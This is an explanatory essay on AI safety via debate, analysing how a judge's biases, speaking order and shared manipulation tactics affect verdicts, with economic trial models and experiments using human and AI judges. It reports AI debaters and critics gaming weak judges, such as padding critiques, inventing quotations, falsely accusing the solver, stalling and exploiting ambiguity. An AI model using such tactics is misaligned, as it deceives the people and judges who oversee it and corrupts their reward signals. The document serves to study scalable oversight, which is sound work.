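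Designers who know about a bias can try to compensate for it. Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to cancel an advantage from speaking first or second, some of which are more useful than others against a bias towards one answer.

One way to correct for the effect of speaking order is to hold two debates on each question, with the order reversed, and have the judge compare the debaters' performance across both. This doesn't affect a bias towards an answer. Suppose that speaking last is worth 0.3 in log-odds and that the judge has a bias of 2 against the truth. In the earlier example, the honest debater ends at −0.2 when speaking last and −0.8 when speaking first. Averaging the two gives −0.5, which removes the 0.3 but leaves the full bias of 2.

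If the same answer wins after the debaters swap sides, one debater's greater skill can't explain the result, but the judge's bias still can. A false answer that the judge favours would win whoever defends it, just as a true answer would.

Another suggestion is to give extra points to the answer the judge is biased against. Go does this for the second player, who receives points called *komi* (6.5, according to Irving and colleagues) to make up for moving second. In a debate, if the judge's bias against an answer is exactly 2 in log-odds, adding 2 to that answer's log-odds restores the right verdict.

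A handicap requires scores, and a judge who only names a winner doesn't provide them. Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask people for such scores, but pointed out that noisy verdicts can replace them, because the share of votes an answer receives shows how close the decision was. This works only if the votes vary enough. If every judge has the same strong bias and votes the same way, the votes don't show how large a handicap would reverse the result.

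Signal detection theory offers a similar correction. It separates how well a judge can tell true claims from false ones (*sensitivity*) from how convincing a claim must seem before the judge accepts it (the *criterion*). Suppose researchers test a judge on 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. The judge accepts 690 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones, making 380 mistakes. This judge is too reluctant to say "true". The standard version of the theory assumes that how convincing claims seem follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false claims. Under that assumption, lowering the criterion to the midpoint between the two curves' peaks would lead the judge to accept about 840 true claims and 160 false ones, making about 320 mistakes. The remaining mistakes come from limited sensitivity, so changing the criterion cannot remove them.

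The researchers can count these mistakes only because they already know which claims are true. On questions without known answers, they would see that the judge accepts 38% of the claims, but they couldn't tell whether that is too few. For the same reason, designers have to use questions with known answers to set the size of a handicap, and must then assume that the bias is the same on the questions they care about.

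Adding points to the disfavoured answer to offset judges' average bias can still cause errors if the bias varies between questions. Suppose judges favour the answer "this safety scheme will work" by 2 points on average, so the designers add 2 points to the answer "it won't". If the judge has no bias on a particular question and the evidence favours the scheme by 1.5 points, the added points turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The designers must also be able to identify the disfavoured answer without knowing which answer is true. They can therefore add points to the pessimistic answer, but they can't correct a bias against whichever answer is true.

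### Whether costly evidence cancels a jury's bias

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996), an economic study of trials, concluded that competition between the two sides could correct a biased jury without anyone having to measure the bias. In its model, the plaintiff and the defendant pay to produce evidence and present only some of it. The jury starts with a belief that favours one side and naively treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would justify, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

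Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains the model with coin flips. Heads are evidence for the plaintiff, tails are evidence for the defendant, and the jury has to estimate how often the coin lands heads. The jury's initial bias works like flips that the jury counted before the trial.

A simpler version without a biased jury makes it easier to see why the bias can disappear. *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, by Gong and McAfee, adapts this version from Froeb and Kobayashi's earlier work. Let P be the share of all the evidence that favours the plaintiff, and c the cost of examining one piece. The plaintiff must examine 1/P pieces on average to find a useful one, so each useful piece costs c/P. For the defendant, it costs c/(1 − P). The side with the better case therefore pays less for each useful piece. The jury awards the plaintiff a share of the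 claim equal to the plaintiff's share of the evidence presented. If each side pays its own costs, the plaintiff presents P²(1 − P)/c pieces at equilibrium and the defendant presents P(1 − P)²/c. The plaintiff's share of the evidence presented is then exactly P.

To add a bias to these equations, suppose the jury starts as if it had already seen some evidence for the defendant. Suppose also that 60% of the evidence favours the plaintiff and that examining one piece costs a thousandth of the amount claimed. Each side keeps gathering evidence until the next useful piece would cost more than it would gain.

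| Jury's initial bias, in pieces of evidence for the defendant | Pieces the plaintiff presents | Pieces the defendant presents | Share awarded to the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 96 | 60% |
| 60 | 144 | 36 | 60% |
| 120 | 148 | 0 | 55% |
| 400 | 90 | 0 | 18% |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When the bias is worth 60 pieces of evidence, the defendant saves money by presenting 60 fewer, and the award doesn't change. When it is worth 120, the defendant presents none and can't cut back further, so the bias begins to affect the award. At 600, the plaintiff presents none either.

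Farmer and Pecorino challenged Froeb and Kobayashi's conclusion in *Does jury bias matter?* (2000). They point out that people can decide not to sue or not to defend themselves, and find that a strongly biased jury tends to lower the quality of the cases that plaintiffs bring and defendants contest. They also find that a different form of bias generally does change the outcome. According to Botelho, this bias multiplies the jury's estimate instead of adding to it.

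In the simple equations, a bias that multiplies the weight of one side's evidence can still affect the award. If the jury counts each piece of the plaintiff's evidence at half its value, the two sides still present evidence in the ratio 60 to 40, but the jury treats it as 30 to 40 and awards the plaintiff 43%. The bias gives the favoured side no reason to present relatively less, so nothing offsets it. Belief bias is more like this than like a fixed head start, because it changes how the judge weighs each argument.

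Botelho found an even worse outcome when the court itself chooses whose evidence to rely on. In her numerical examples, both sides know the true level of damages and the court has a prior belief about it. At equilibrium, a court that initially leans one way listens only to the side that supports its belief. A court that starts with an estimate of 80% ends at 83%, whether the true figure is 20%, 50% or 80%. Each side must present one or two pieces of evidence, so the examples don't show what would happen in a longer trial.

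An even-handed court can also produce biased results. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, modelled a court that treats both sides' evidence identically, and found that the outcome favours the side that can gather evidence more cheaply. They consider correcting this with taxes or subsidies on evidence, but conclude that courts generally lack the information to set them. A handicap in debate has the same problem. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, found a bias towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation of the evidence. That bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court gets better at distinguishing the interpretations.

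Froeb and Kobayashi's mechanism doesn't exist in a debate where arguments are free. In feature debate, each debater has N free turns. The favoured debater saves nothing by leaving some unused, so both sides use their strongest arguments and the judge's bias stays in the verdict. Free evidence would also break the jury model. If each side could present up to 100 useful pieces, both would present all 100, and an unbiased jury would award the plaintiff 50% whatever the facts were. A bias worth 60 pieces for the defendant would reduce that to 38%.

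The designers of a debate could penalise each statement, for instance by deducting points, which would give a favoured debater a reason to say less. But in the jury model the award matches the facts only because useful evidence is easier for the side with the better case to produce. If a model can produce a misleading argument as easily as a sound one, the same equations give each side half the award, whichever side is right. A penalty would therefore help only if Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, already held for the judge in question.

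## Biases that both debaters can exploit

A judge's trust in long speeches or technical vocabulary is a *shared bias*, because either debater can exploit it. In a simple model of debate as a zero-sum game, a shared bias does no harm if both debaters exploit it equally, since neither gains on the other and the stronger evidence still wins. This result depends on assumptions that may not hold in real debates.

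### The cancellation argument

In this section Alice defends the true answer and Bob defends a false one. *Manipulation* means anything that makes a debater's case look stronger to the judge without adding evidence. If the judge starts at 50%, the final score for Alice's answer, in log-odds, is

score = evidence gap + Alice's manipulation − Bob's manipulation.

Alice wins if the score is above 0. Suppose each debater can manipulate by any amount up to a limit M. Each does better by manipulating more, whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both manipulate by M. The manipulation then cancels, because the score is the evidence gap plus M minus M.

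In the example from the previous section, Alice's arguments (2.0, 1.5 and 1.0) total 4.5 and Bob's (1.5, 1.0 and 0.5) total 3.0. If both debaters can make each of their own arguments look stronger by 1, the totals become 7.5 and 6.0. The gap is still 1.5, so the judge is still 82% confident in the truth.

Debate has this advantage over advice from a single model. If Bob were the judge's only adviser, he could present a case worth 6.0 for the false answer, and nothing would offset it.

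But the argument protects the true answer without protecting honest ways of defending it. If Alice doesn't inflate her arguments but Bob does, the totals are 4.5 and 6.0, and the judge's confidence in the true answer falls to 18%. Training would therefore teach both debaters to manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues hope that the most convincing debaters will be those who reveal subtle arguments and counterpoints rather than those best at misleading salesmanship, but with this judge a debater needs both skills.

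Telling debaters to behave well may not stop them from exploiting a judge's biases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker AI judge. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution. Both groups were trained with the same reward, and both learned the same adversarial, nitpicking style.

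The cancellation argument assumes that:

- manipulation adds a fixed amount to the score;
- both sides have equally effective tricks available;
- both debaters are equally good at using them;
- using a trick leaves a debater with just as much room for evidence.

### Tricks that help weak arguments more

Some departures from the first assumption are mild. If the judge's bias doubles the apparent strength of every argument, the totals become 9.0 and 6.0. Alice still wins, but the judge's confidence rises from 82% to 95%.

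A trick does more damage if it helps weak arguments more than strong ones. Suppose the judge can't follow technical language and gives any argument phrased that way a strength of at least 2.0. Alice's best argument gains nothing, because its strength is already 2.0. Her other two rise to 2.0, and so do all three of Bob's. Both sides now total 6.0 and the gap is 0. Alice and Bob used the trick equally well, but it added 1.5 to her total and 3.0 to his because his arguments were weaker.

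### When one side can manipulate more

Now suppose manipulation is additive again, but Alice can inflate each of her arguments by only 0.5 while Bob can inflate each of his by 1. Both totals are 6.0, which leaves the judge at 50%. In general, the judge still favors the side defending the truth if that side's disadvantage in manipulation is smaller than the evidence gap.

Equal skill is easier to arrange than equal access to tricks. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute, so they propose using the same model for both. But the same model can have different tricks available depending on its role and the answer it defends.

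Kenton and colleagues ran preliminary experiments without a word limit for critiques. The critic, who spoke last, wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also left the critic less room for explanations of subtle errors that could have helped the judge.

A debater defending a falsehood often has more ways to exploit the judge's biases, because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. The liar can pick the falsehood that best suits the judge's weaknesses, as the liar in the handwritten-digit experiment could pick any of nine wrong digits. If each of nine falsehoods had an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge, at least one would work 61% of the time. When debaters choose their own answers, both can adopt the most appealing falsehood, so the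 judge's weakness for that kind of appeal works like a bias in favour of one answer.

Debates between people have revealed other advantages for the dishonest side. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates at OpenAI in 2019 about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones to take control of the discussion. They could also respond to an attack on a claim by saying they had meant something else. They broke problems down in misleading ways, so that a series of true statements led to a false conclusion. In early experiments, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably reach the right answer.

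An honest debater can also use ambiguity but gains less from it, because ambiguity is most useful to a debater whose argument has a flaw to hide.

Telling the truth also has advantages, especially when the judge can check facts. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small area contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the area. Bob now has to invent an explanation that fits this fact too, and the argument narrows until a pixel can settle it. In informal play, the researchers found lying extremely difficult once the players were skilled, but they left formal tests to later work.

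A talk published by FAR.AI, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes a more systematic experiment by Akbir Khan and others, in which judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became better at winning. This suggests that persuasive skill helped the truthful side more. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the clearest successes of this kind come from debates about a text the judge can't see. Debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the text too, so some of the benefit probably comes from debaters finding the right passages to quote.

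### When tricks replace evidence

So far, the debaters could manipulate the judge by inflating their arguments without giving any up. A debater with only three turns may have to choose between spending a turn on manipulation and using it to make another argument.

Suppose the judge treats a move with no content, such as an impressive statement of confidence, as an argument of some fixed strength. Either debater can use this empty move as often as they like, and each will use it in place of any real argument that is weaker. In the table, italics mark the empty moves.

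| Judge's weight for the empty move | Alice's best three moves | Bob's best three moves | Score | Judge's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0, *0.8* | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1.2 | 2.0, 1.5, *1.2* | 1.5, *1.2*, *1.2* | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.6 | 2.0, *1.6*, *1.6* | *1.6*, *1.6*, *1.6* | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2.2 | *2.2*, *2.2*, *2.2* | *2.2*, *2.2*, *2.2* | 0 | 50% |

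At 2.2, the empty move beats even Alice's best argument. Both debaters use it three times, so the bias cancels exactly, but the judge hears no evidence. More rounds wouldn't help, because both debaters would fill them with the same move.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for debates in which messages don't directly affect the debaters' payoffs. Each debater wants the judge to accept an assigned answer, and can say the same things whether or not that answer is true. Such a debate always has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information about the truth. In the worst case, even a judge who reasons perfectly does no better with the debate than without it.

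The proof shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee informative debates. It doesn't rule them out, and Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have observed them. Feature debate avoids the problem because the judge can check one disputed fact. That is enough to deter lying, so the facts limit what each debater can say. An empty move worth 2.2 removes that protection because debaters can use it whatever the facts are.

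Limiting repetition would bring some of the evidence back into the debate. If each debater could use the empty move only once, Alice would score 2.2 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 5.7 and Bob 2.2 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.7, a gap of 1.0. With a fourth turn, both could also present all three of their real arguments, and the gap would return to 1.5. But such a rule is hard to enforce. Kovařík and Carey point out that software can block an exact repetition, but somebody has to judge whether a new sentence only rephrases an old point. A judge who is impressed by the empty move may not notice when a debater repeats it in different words.

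*Stalling* also uses up time that could go to evidence. Kovařík and Carey describe misleading arguments that look plausible and take a lot of explaining to refute. In a debate about whether a program is secure, for example, Bob might point out that one function accepts unchecked input. The program looks unsafe until Alice shows that an earlier function checks all input. Both facts are true, but the judge has learned nothing about the program's real weaknesses.

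If Alice needs two turns to explain away a point that Bob made in one, she has one turn left for her best argument, worth 2.0, while Bob has two left for arguments worth 1.5 and 1.0. The judge ends at −0.5, which is 38% confidence in the truth. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can contain enough of these distractions for a dishonest debater to keep raising them until the judge runs out of patience and relies on a first impression.

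### Exposing a trick

An honest debater may do better to expose an opponent's trick than to use the same one. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. They also recommend short statements, so that a debater would need several to manipulate the judge seriously and the opponent would have time to object.

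Exposing a trick takes a turn, though, so the debater has to give up an argument. Suppose Bob inflates each of his arguments by 1 and Alice inflates none of hers. If she ignores the trick, she loses by 1.5. If she gives up her weakest argument to expose it, and the judge then disregards all the inflation, she wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Exposing the trick wins her the debate only if the judge disregards more than five sixths of the inflation.

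Exposing a misleading argument works best when it gives the judge something to check without relying on the biased impression. Barnes and colleagues added *cross-examination* to their debates for this purpose. A debater asks several copies of the opponent, who can't communicate with each other, what an earlier statement meant. If the argument depends on ambiguity, the copies either commit to one meaning, which the honest debater can attack, or contradict each other, which the judge can see without understanding the physics.

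Exposing a trick fails when the judge's bias also affects how they hear the exposure. A judge who trusts technical language may find a plain explanation of the trick less convincing than the trick itself. *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (2018) models this possibility as a formal game in which one player constructs an account of the facts and the other attacks it before a jury. An attack's effectiveness depends on the jury's prejudices about the players. In a simpler example from Irving and colleagues, Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point. Even if Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the powerful one.

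Kovařík and Carey suggest a *meta-debate* about whether somebody is arguing fairly. They warn that it can be harder to judge than the original question, so it might not solve this problem.

A judge may also have the opposite bias and believe accusations too easily, which debaters can exploit by making baseless accusations of trickery. Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts even though the solver also wrote in capital letters and made accusations, so a right of reply can help without making either debater more honest.

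Elasky and colleagues found that criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In their experiment, a strong model answered programming and visual logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the verdicts for three of the five pairs of models tested, and both conditions held in those three. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment doesn't show whether either would be enough alone.

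Human judges don't reliably notice manipulation on their own. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, only 30% of the analysed participants correctly said afterwards which side had used a biased style. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about it after the verdict, so some people may have been more suspicious of the side they had already rejected. The opponent never exposed the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added it to the other side's.

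### The advantage of speaking last

Speaking order can produce a shared bias too. The last speaker can benefit because their speech is fresh in the judge's memory, and can make bolder claims because nobody will answer them. In other debates, speaking first may be better, because the judge interprets everything that follows in light of the opening speech. Liu and colleagues found an advantage of this kind among their human judges.

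Kovařík and Carey measure the advantage of speaking last in feature debate. Suppose the judge's final estimate is 40% when the debater arguing for the lower answer speaks last, and 70% when the debater arguing for the higher answer does. If the last speaker is chosen at random, every answer from 40% to 70% is equally good for the debaters. If they give two different answers in that range, the last speaker gains a payoff equal to the difference between them, up to 0.3.

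The debate's worst-case error is also at least half the width of the range, because optimal debaters may give the answer at either end. If the correct answer is 55%, both ends are 15 points away from it. If the correct answer is anything else, one end is further away.

Designers can measure this gap without knowing the correct answer, which makes it a useful warning sign. In the digit experiment with six pixels, the order of moves mattered much less when the liar had to commit to one false digit. With commitment, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when moving last and 87.4% when moving first, compared with 81.5% and 67.4% without it.

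A debate can fail even when the gap is small. When both debaters use the empty move worth 2.2, the gap is zero because the judge ends at 50% in either order, but the evidence would have justified 82%.

Kovařík and Carey also describe debates in which the gap is as large as it can be. Suppose the question is whether a program has an odd number of buggy modules, and the judge thinks bugs are very rare. After hearing about one buggy module, the judge is almost certain that there are no others, so the number is odd. Hearing about a second makes the judge almost certain that the number is even. If there are enough buggy modules left to reveal, the last speaker can always choose the outcome by revealing another or mentioning something irrelevant. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, because a debate isn't working if every new statement still reverses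 that opinion near the end.

Randomising the speaking order makes the game fair to the debaters, but doesn't make the verdicts correct. Suppose the judge adds 2 to the last speaker's case. If Alice's evidence is stronger by 1.5, she leads by 3.5 when she speaks last and trails by 0.5 when Bob does. Each debater wins half the time, so a reward based only on winning gives neither a reason to prefer the truth.

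Averaging the scores from both orders gives 1.5 again. Verdicts without scores are less useful, because each debater wins once and the result is a tie. Averaging removes the order effect completely only if the effect is worth the same to both debaters. If the judge instead counts the last argument double, each debater saves their strongest argument for the end, and Alice's scores are 3.5 and 0. Their average is 1.75 rather than 1.5, which slightly favours the debater with the strongest single argument.

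What designers swap also matters. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which studies AI models on questions without consensus answers, the judge reads the debaters' arguments in both orders and the researchers average the scores. This corrects for the judge's preference for a position on the page, but it doesn't remove the advantage a debater gains by writing the last speech knowing that nobody can reply. To remove that advantage, the debaters would have to hold a new debate with their turns reversed or make their statements simultaneously. Barnes and colleagues adopted simultaneous statements partly for this reason, though Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous debate may be noisier and harder to learn.

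### When zero-sum play still rewards honesty

A shared bias doesn't have to cancel exactly for the true answer to win. In the additive model, the condition is

evidence gap among the arguments actually presented > Bob's manipulation − Alice's manipulation.

The left-hand side counts only the evidence left after tricks and stalling have used up some of the turns. The right-hand side includes any advantage from speaking order and excludes whatever the judge disregards because of an exposure. When the debaters choose their own answers, the condition must hold against every false answer, including the one that best exploits this judge's weaknesses.

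To reward honest *methods*, the judge must penalize inflated arguments as well as disregard them. If Bob argues honestly, Alice uses all three of her arguments and wins by 1.5. If he inflates his arguments and she exposes him completely, she uses up a turn doing so and wins by only 0.5. When rewards depend on the score, Bob therefore gains 1.0 by inflating, even though he is caught. Honesty becomes the better strategy only if the judge deducts more than 1.0 from his score for the attempt. Alice must also remain able to spot the inflation. Irving and colleagues worry that once both debaters have become honest, they may forget how to point out lies, and then one of them can start winning by lying again.

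## Experiments with biased human and AI judges

In theory, debate can overcome a judge's bias towards one answer if the evidence gap is large enough, and a shared bias does little harm if both debaters can exploit it equally. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions with human judges and language models.

Many experiments on debate compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In early comparisons by Michael and others (2023), Khan and others (2024) and Kenton and others (2024), debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the text under discussion.

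Part of debate's early advantage may have come from a biased judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. To address this, researchers led by Samuel Arnesen first trained a calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, and then trained the debaters through self-play (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Later experiments have mostly left the judge's biases in place.

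### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closest to testing an answer-favouring bias. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of questioning either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

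| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points), but only because consultancy misled the mainstream judges. The lead among sceptics may be due to chance. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for it, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

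Although both groups gained equally, debate may not work equally well against every prior belief. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so the sceptics' general outlook caused few extra mistakes on these claims. The judges' confidence in their first verdicts is more informative. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong first verdicts held with low confidence (below 40 out of 100), 50.0% of those held with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those held with high confidence (above 70). This fits the condition from feature debate that a larger bias takes a larger evidence gap to overcome. But Rahman and colleagues couldn't assign confidence at random, and the claims that people were most confidently wrong about may also have been the hardest to argue about.

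Debate protected judges from bad advice better than a single consultant did, but it corrected fewer of their mistakes. Mainstream judges who started out right stayed right 87% of the time after a debate, compared with 39.5% after a consultant argued against them. When they started out wrong, debate corrected them about 43% of the time, while a consultant arguing for the truth did so 77.5% of the time.

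The better method therefore depends on how often the consultant is right. Across both groups, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. At those rates, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate's accuracy.

### Trust in the model's own answer

Judges who know that a model is usually right may favour whatever answer it gives. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and knew that it was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help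 people evaluate its answer.

Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, slightly lower than if they had accepted every answer. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a reason to believe it. The list was also a weak aid, since experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

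It is reasonable to start out 75% confident in a model that is right 75% of the time. But on the questions it gets wrong, that starting belief works like a bias of 1.1 in log-odds against the truth. These participants often didn't find or didn't recognise evidence strong enough to overcome it.

Recchia and colleagues tested a very short form of debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it scored 69%, and those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score. The arguments may have helped people, but those who read them did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers. Neither side could reply to the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer debates.

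One precaution is to hide from the judge which answer the model prefers, but judges can often guess. For example, if the question is whether a model is safe to use, judges will expect the model to answer yes.

Recchia and colleagues also recommend comparing debate with a consultant who defends the answer it has chosen, since such a consultant is usually right and so harder to beat. They knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model in that role. Elasky and colleagues made the comparison with AI judges. Their judge saw a model's answer alone, the answer with the model's defence of it, or the answer with both a defence and a critic's opinion. They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

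| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Visual logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Visual logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Consultancy made judges more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. In the three pairs with large gains, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rate of rejecting correct ones. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the other two pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong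 ones only about as well as the judge could from the answer alone.

The gains are evidence that independent criticism can counter a judge's bias towards accepting an answer. They can't be attributed to competition, because the critic was free to agree, both sides could win, and Elasky and colleagues didn't train the debaters to win.

A judge's accuracy may fall on harder questions even if the judge hasn't become more biased. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for such a fall. Judges may find the debates harder to follow without making systematic mistakes that reward dishonesty, or the truth may be losing its advantage, so that debaters on both sides turn to misleading arguments. To help researchers tell these apart, the paper provides solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban in which experts marked the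 errors. Researchers can then check whether a debater who persuaded the judge had pointed to a real flaw. Some of the programming examples contain arguments that correctly call a solution wrong but blame the wrong part of it. A judge who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, which accuracy alone wouldn't reveal.

### Detective stories with one manipulative debater

An experimenter can measure a shared bias by letting one debater exploit it and seeing how far the verdicts move. Liu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches: a selection of facts from the story, an argument and a rebuttal. The models could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent any.

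Each story had one ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four manipulations, and made two versions for each side:

- **Anchoring:** the debater built the later speeches around the facts in its opening.
- **Fallacies:** the debater used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position.
- **Jargon:** the debater described ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
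- **Length:** the debater made a longer argument with an extra supporting reason.

The experiment used 4 ordinary debates and 64 manipulated ones. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing the culprit.

Overall, the manipulations moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate manipulations were similar, but each came from only 72 to 76 people, and none was statistically significant on its own.

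| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulative side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The result for length is also hard to interpret as a bias. The longer arguments contained another relevant reason and more facts, so a careful judge might also have found them more convincing.

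A shift of this size can change the outcome of a close debate. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a manipulation by one side multiplies the odds that a judge chooses that side by 1.44. If 60% of judges would otherwise choose the true culprit, a manipulation by the other side reduces this to 51%. If 55% would, it reduces this to 46%, so the true culprit no longer has a majority.

The manipulations may also have helped the second speaker more than the first. Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker was manipulative and 49.7% when the second speaker was. The estimate of 8.6 points is half that difference. In ordinary debates, participants chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, so manipulation gained the first speaker nothing and the second speaker 21 points. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this comparison is uncertain.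 If the difference is real, the effects of two equally manipulative debaters wouldn't cancel out.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the stories were. When the six AI models that screened the debates judged the ordinary ones, they gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 for the stories where the true side spoke first and 8 out of 12 for the others. This makes it less likely that the first two stories were easier, but doesn't rule it out, since the stories that are hard for models may not be the ones that are hard for people.

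### Whether people can protect themselves

Recognising the manipulative side didn't make participants more accurate. Those who identified it had chosen it less often, but 52% of them found the culprit, compared with 51% of everyone else. The manipulative side was right in half the debates, so a judge who always rejected it for its style would be right in only half of them.

Participants had difficulty detecting manipulation. About 55% reported bias in manipulated debates, but 49% also reported it in ordinary ones. Participants who said they were familiar with the manipulation followed it as often as those who weren't. The most confident participants were right less than half the time.

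Attention to physical evidence looked more promising. Participants who based their explanation on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In the story of a stolen diamond necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. Of those who relied on physical evidence, 85% identified the thief, while many others suspected a colonel because his large pockets could have hidden the necklace. But in a story about a missing football player, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from manipulation, since those who did so still sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time.

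Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before reaching a verdict. They haven't tested whether this would help.

### What one-sided manipulation leaves open

Only one side was manipulative in each debate, so the experiment measures how susceptible people are to manipulation rather than an equilibrium. The cancellation argument is about debates in which both sides exploit the bias, and the statistical model simply assumes that equal manipulation has no net effect.

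Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They rewrote each debate that failed this test until it passed. The average effect may therefore be larger than it would be for manipulations chosen without the test.

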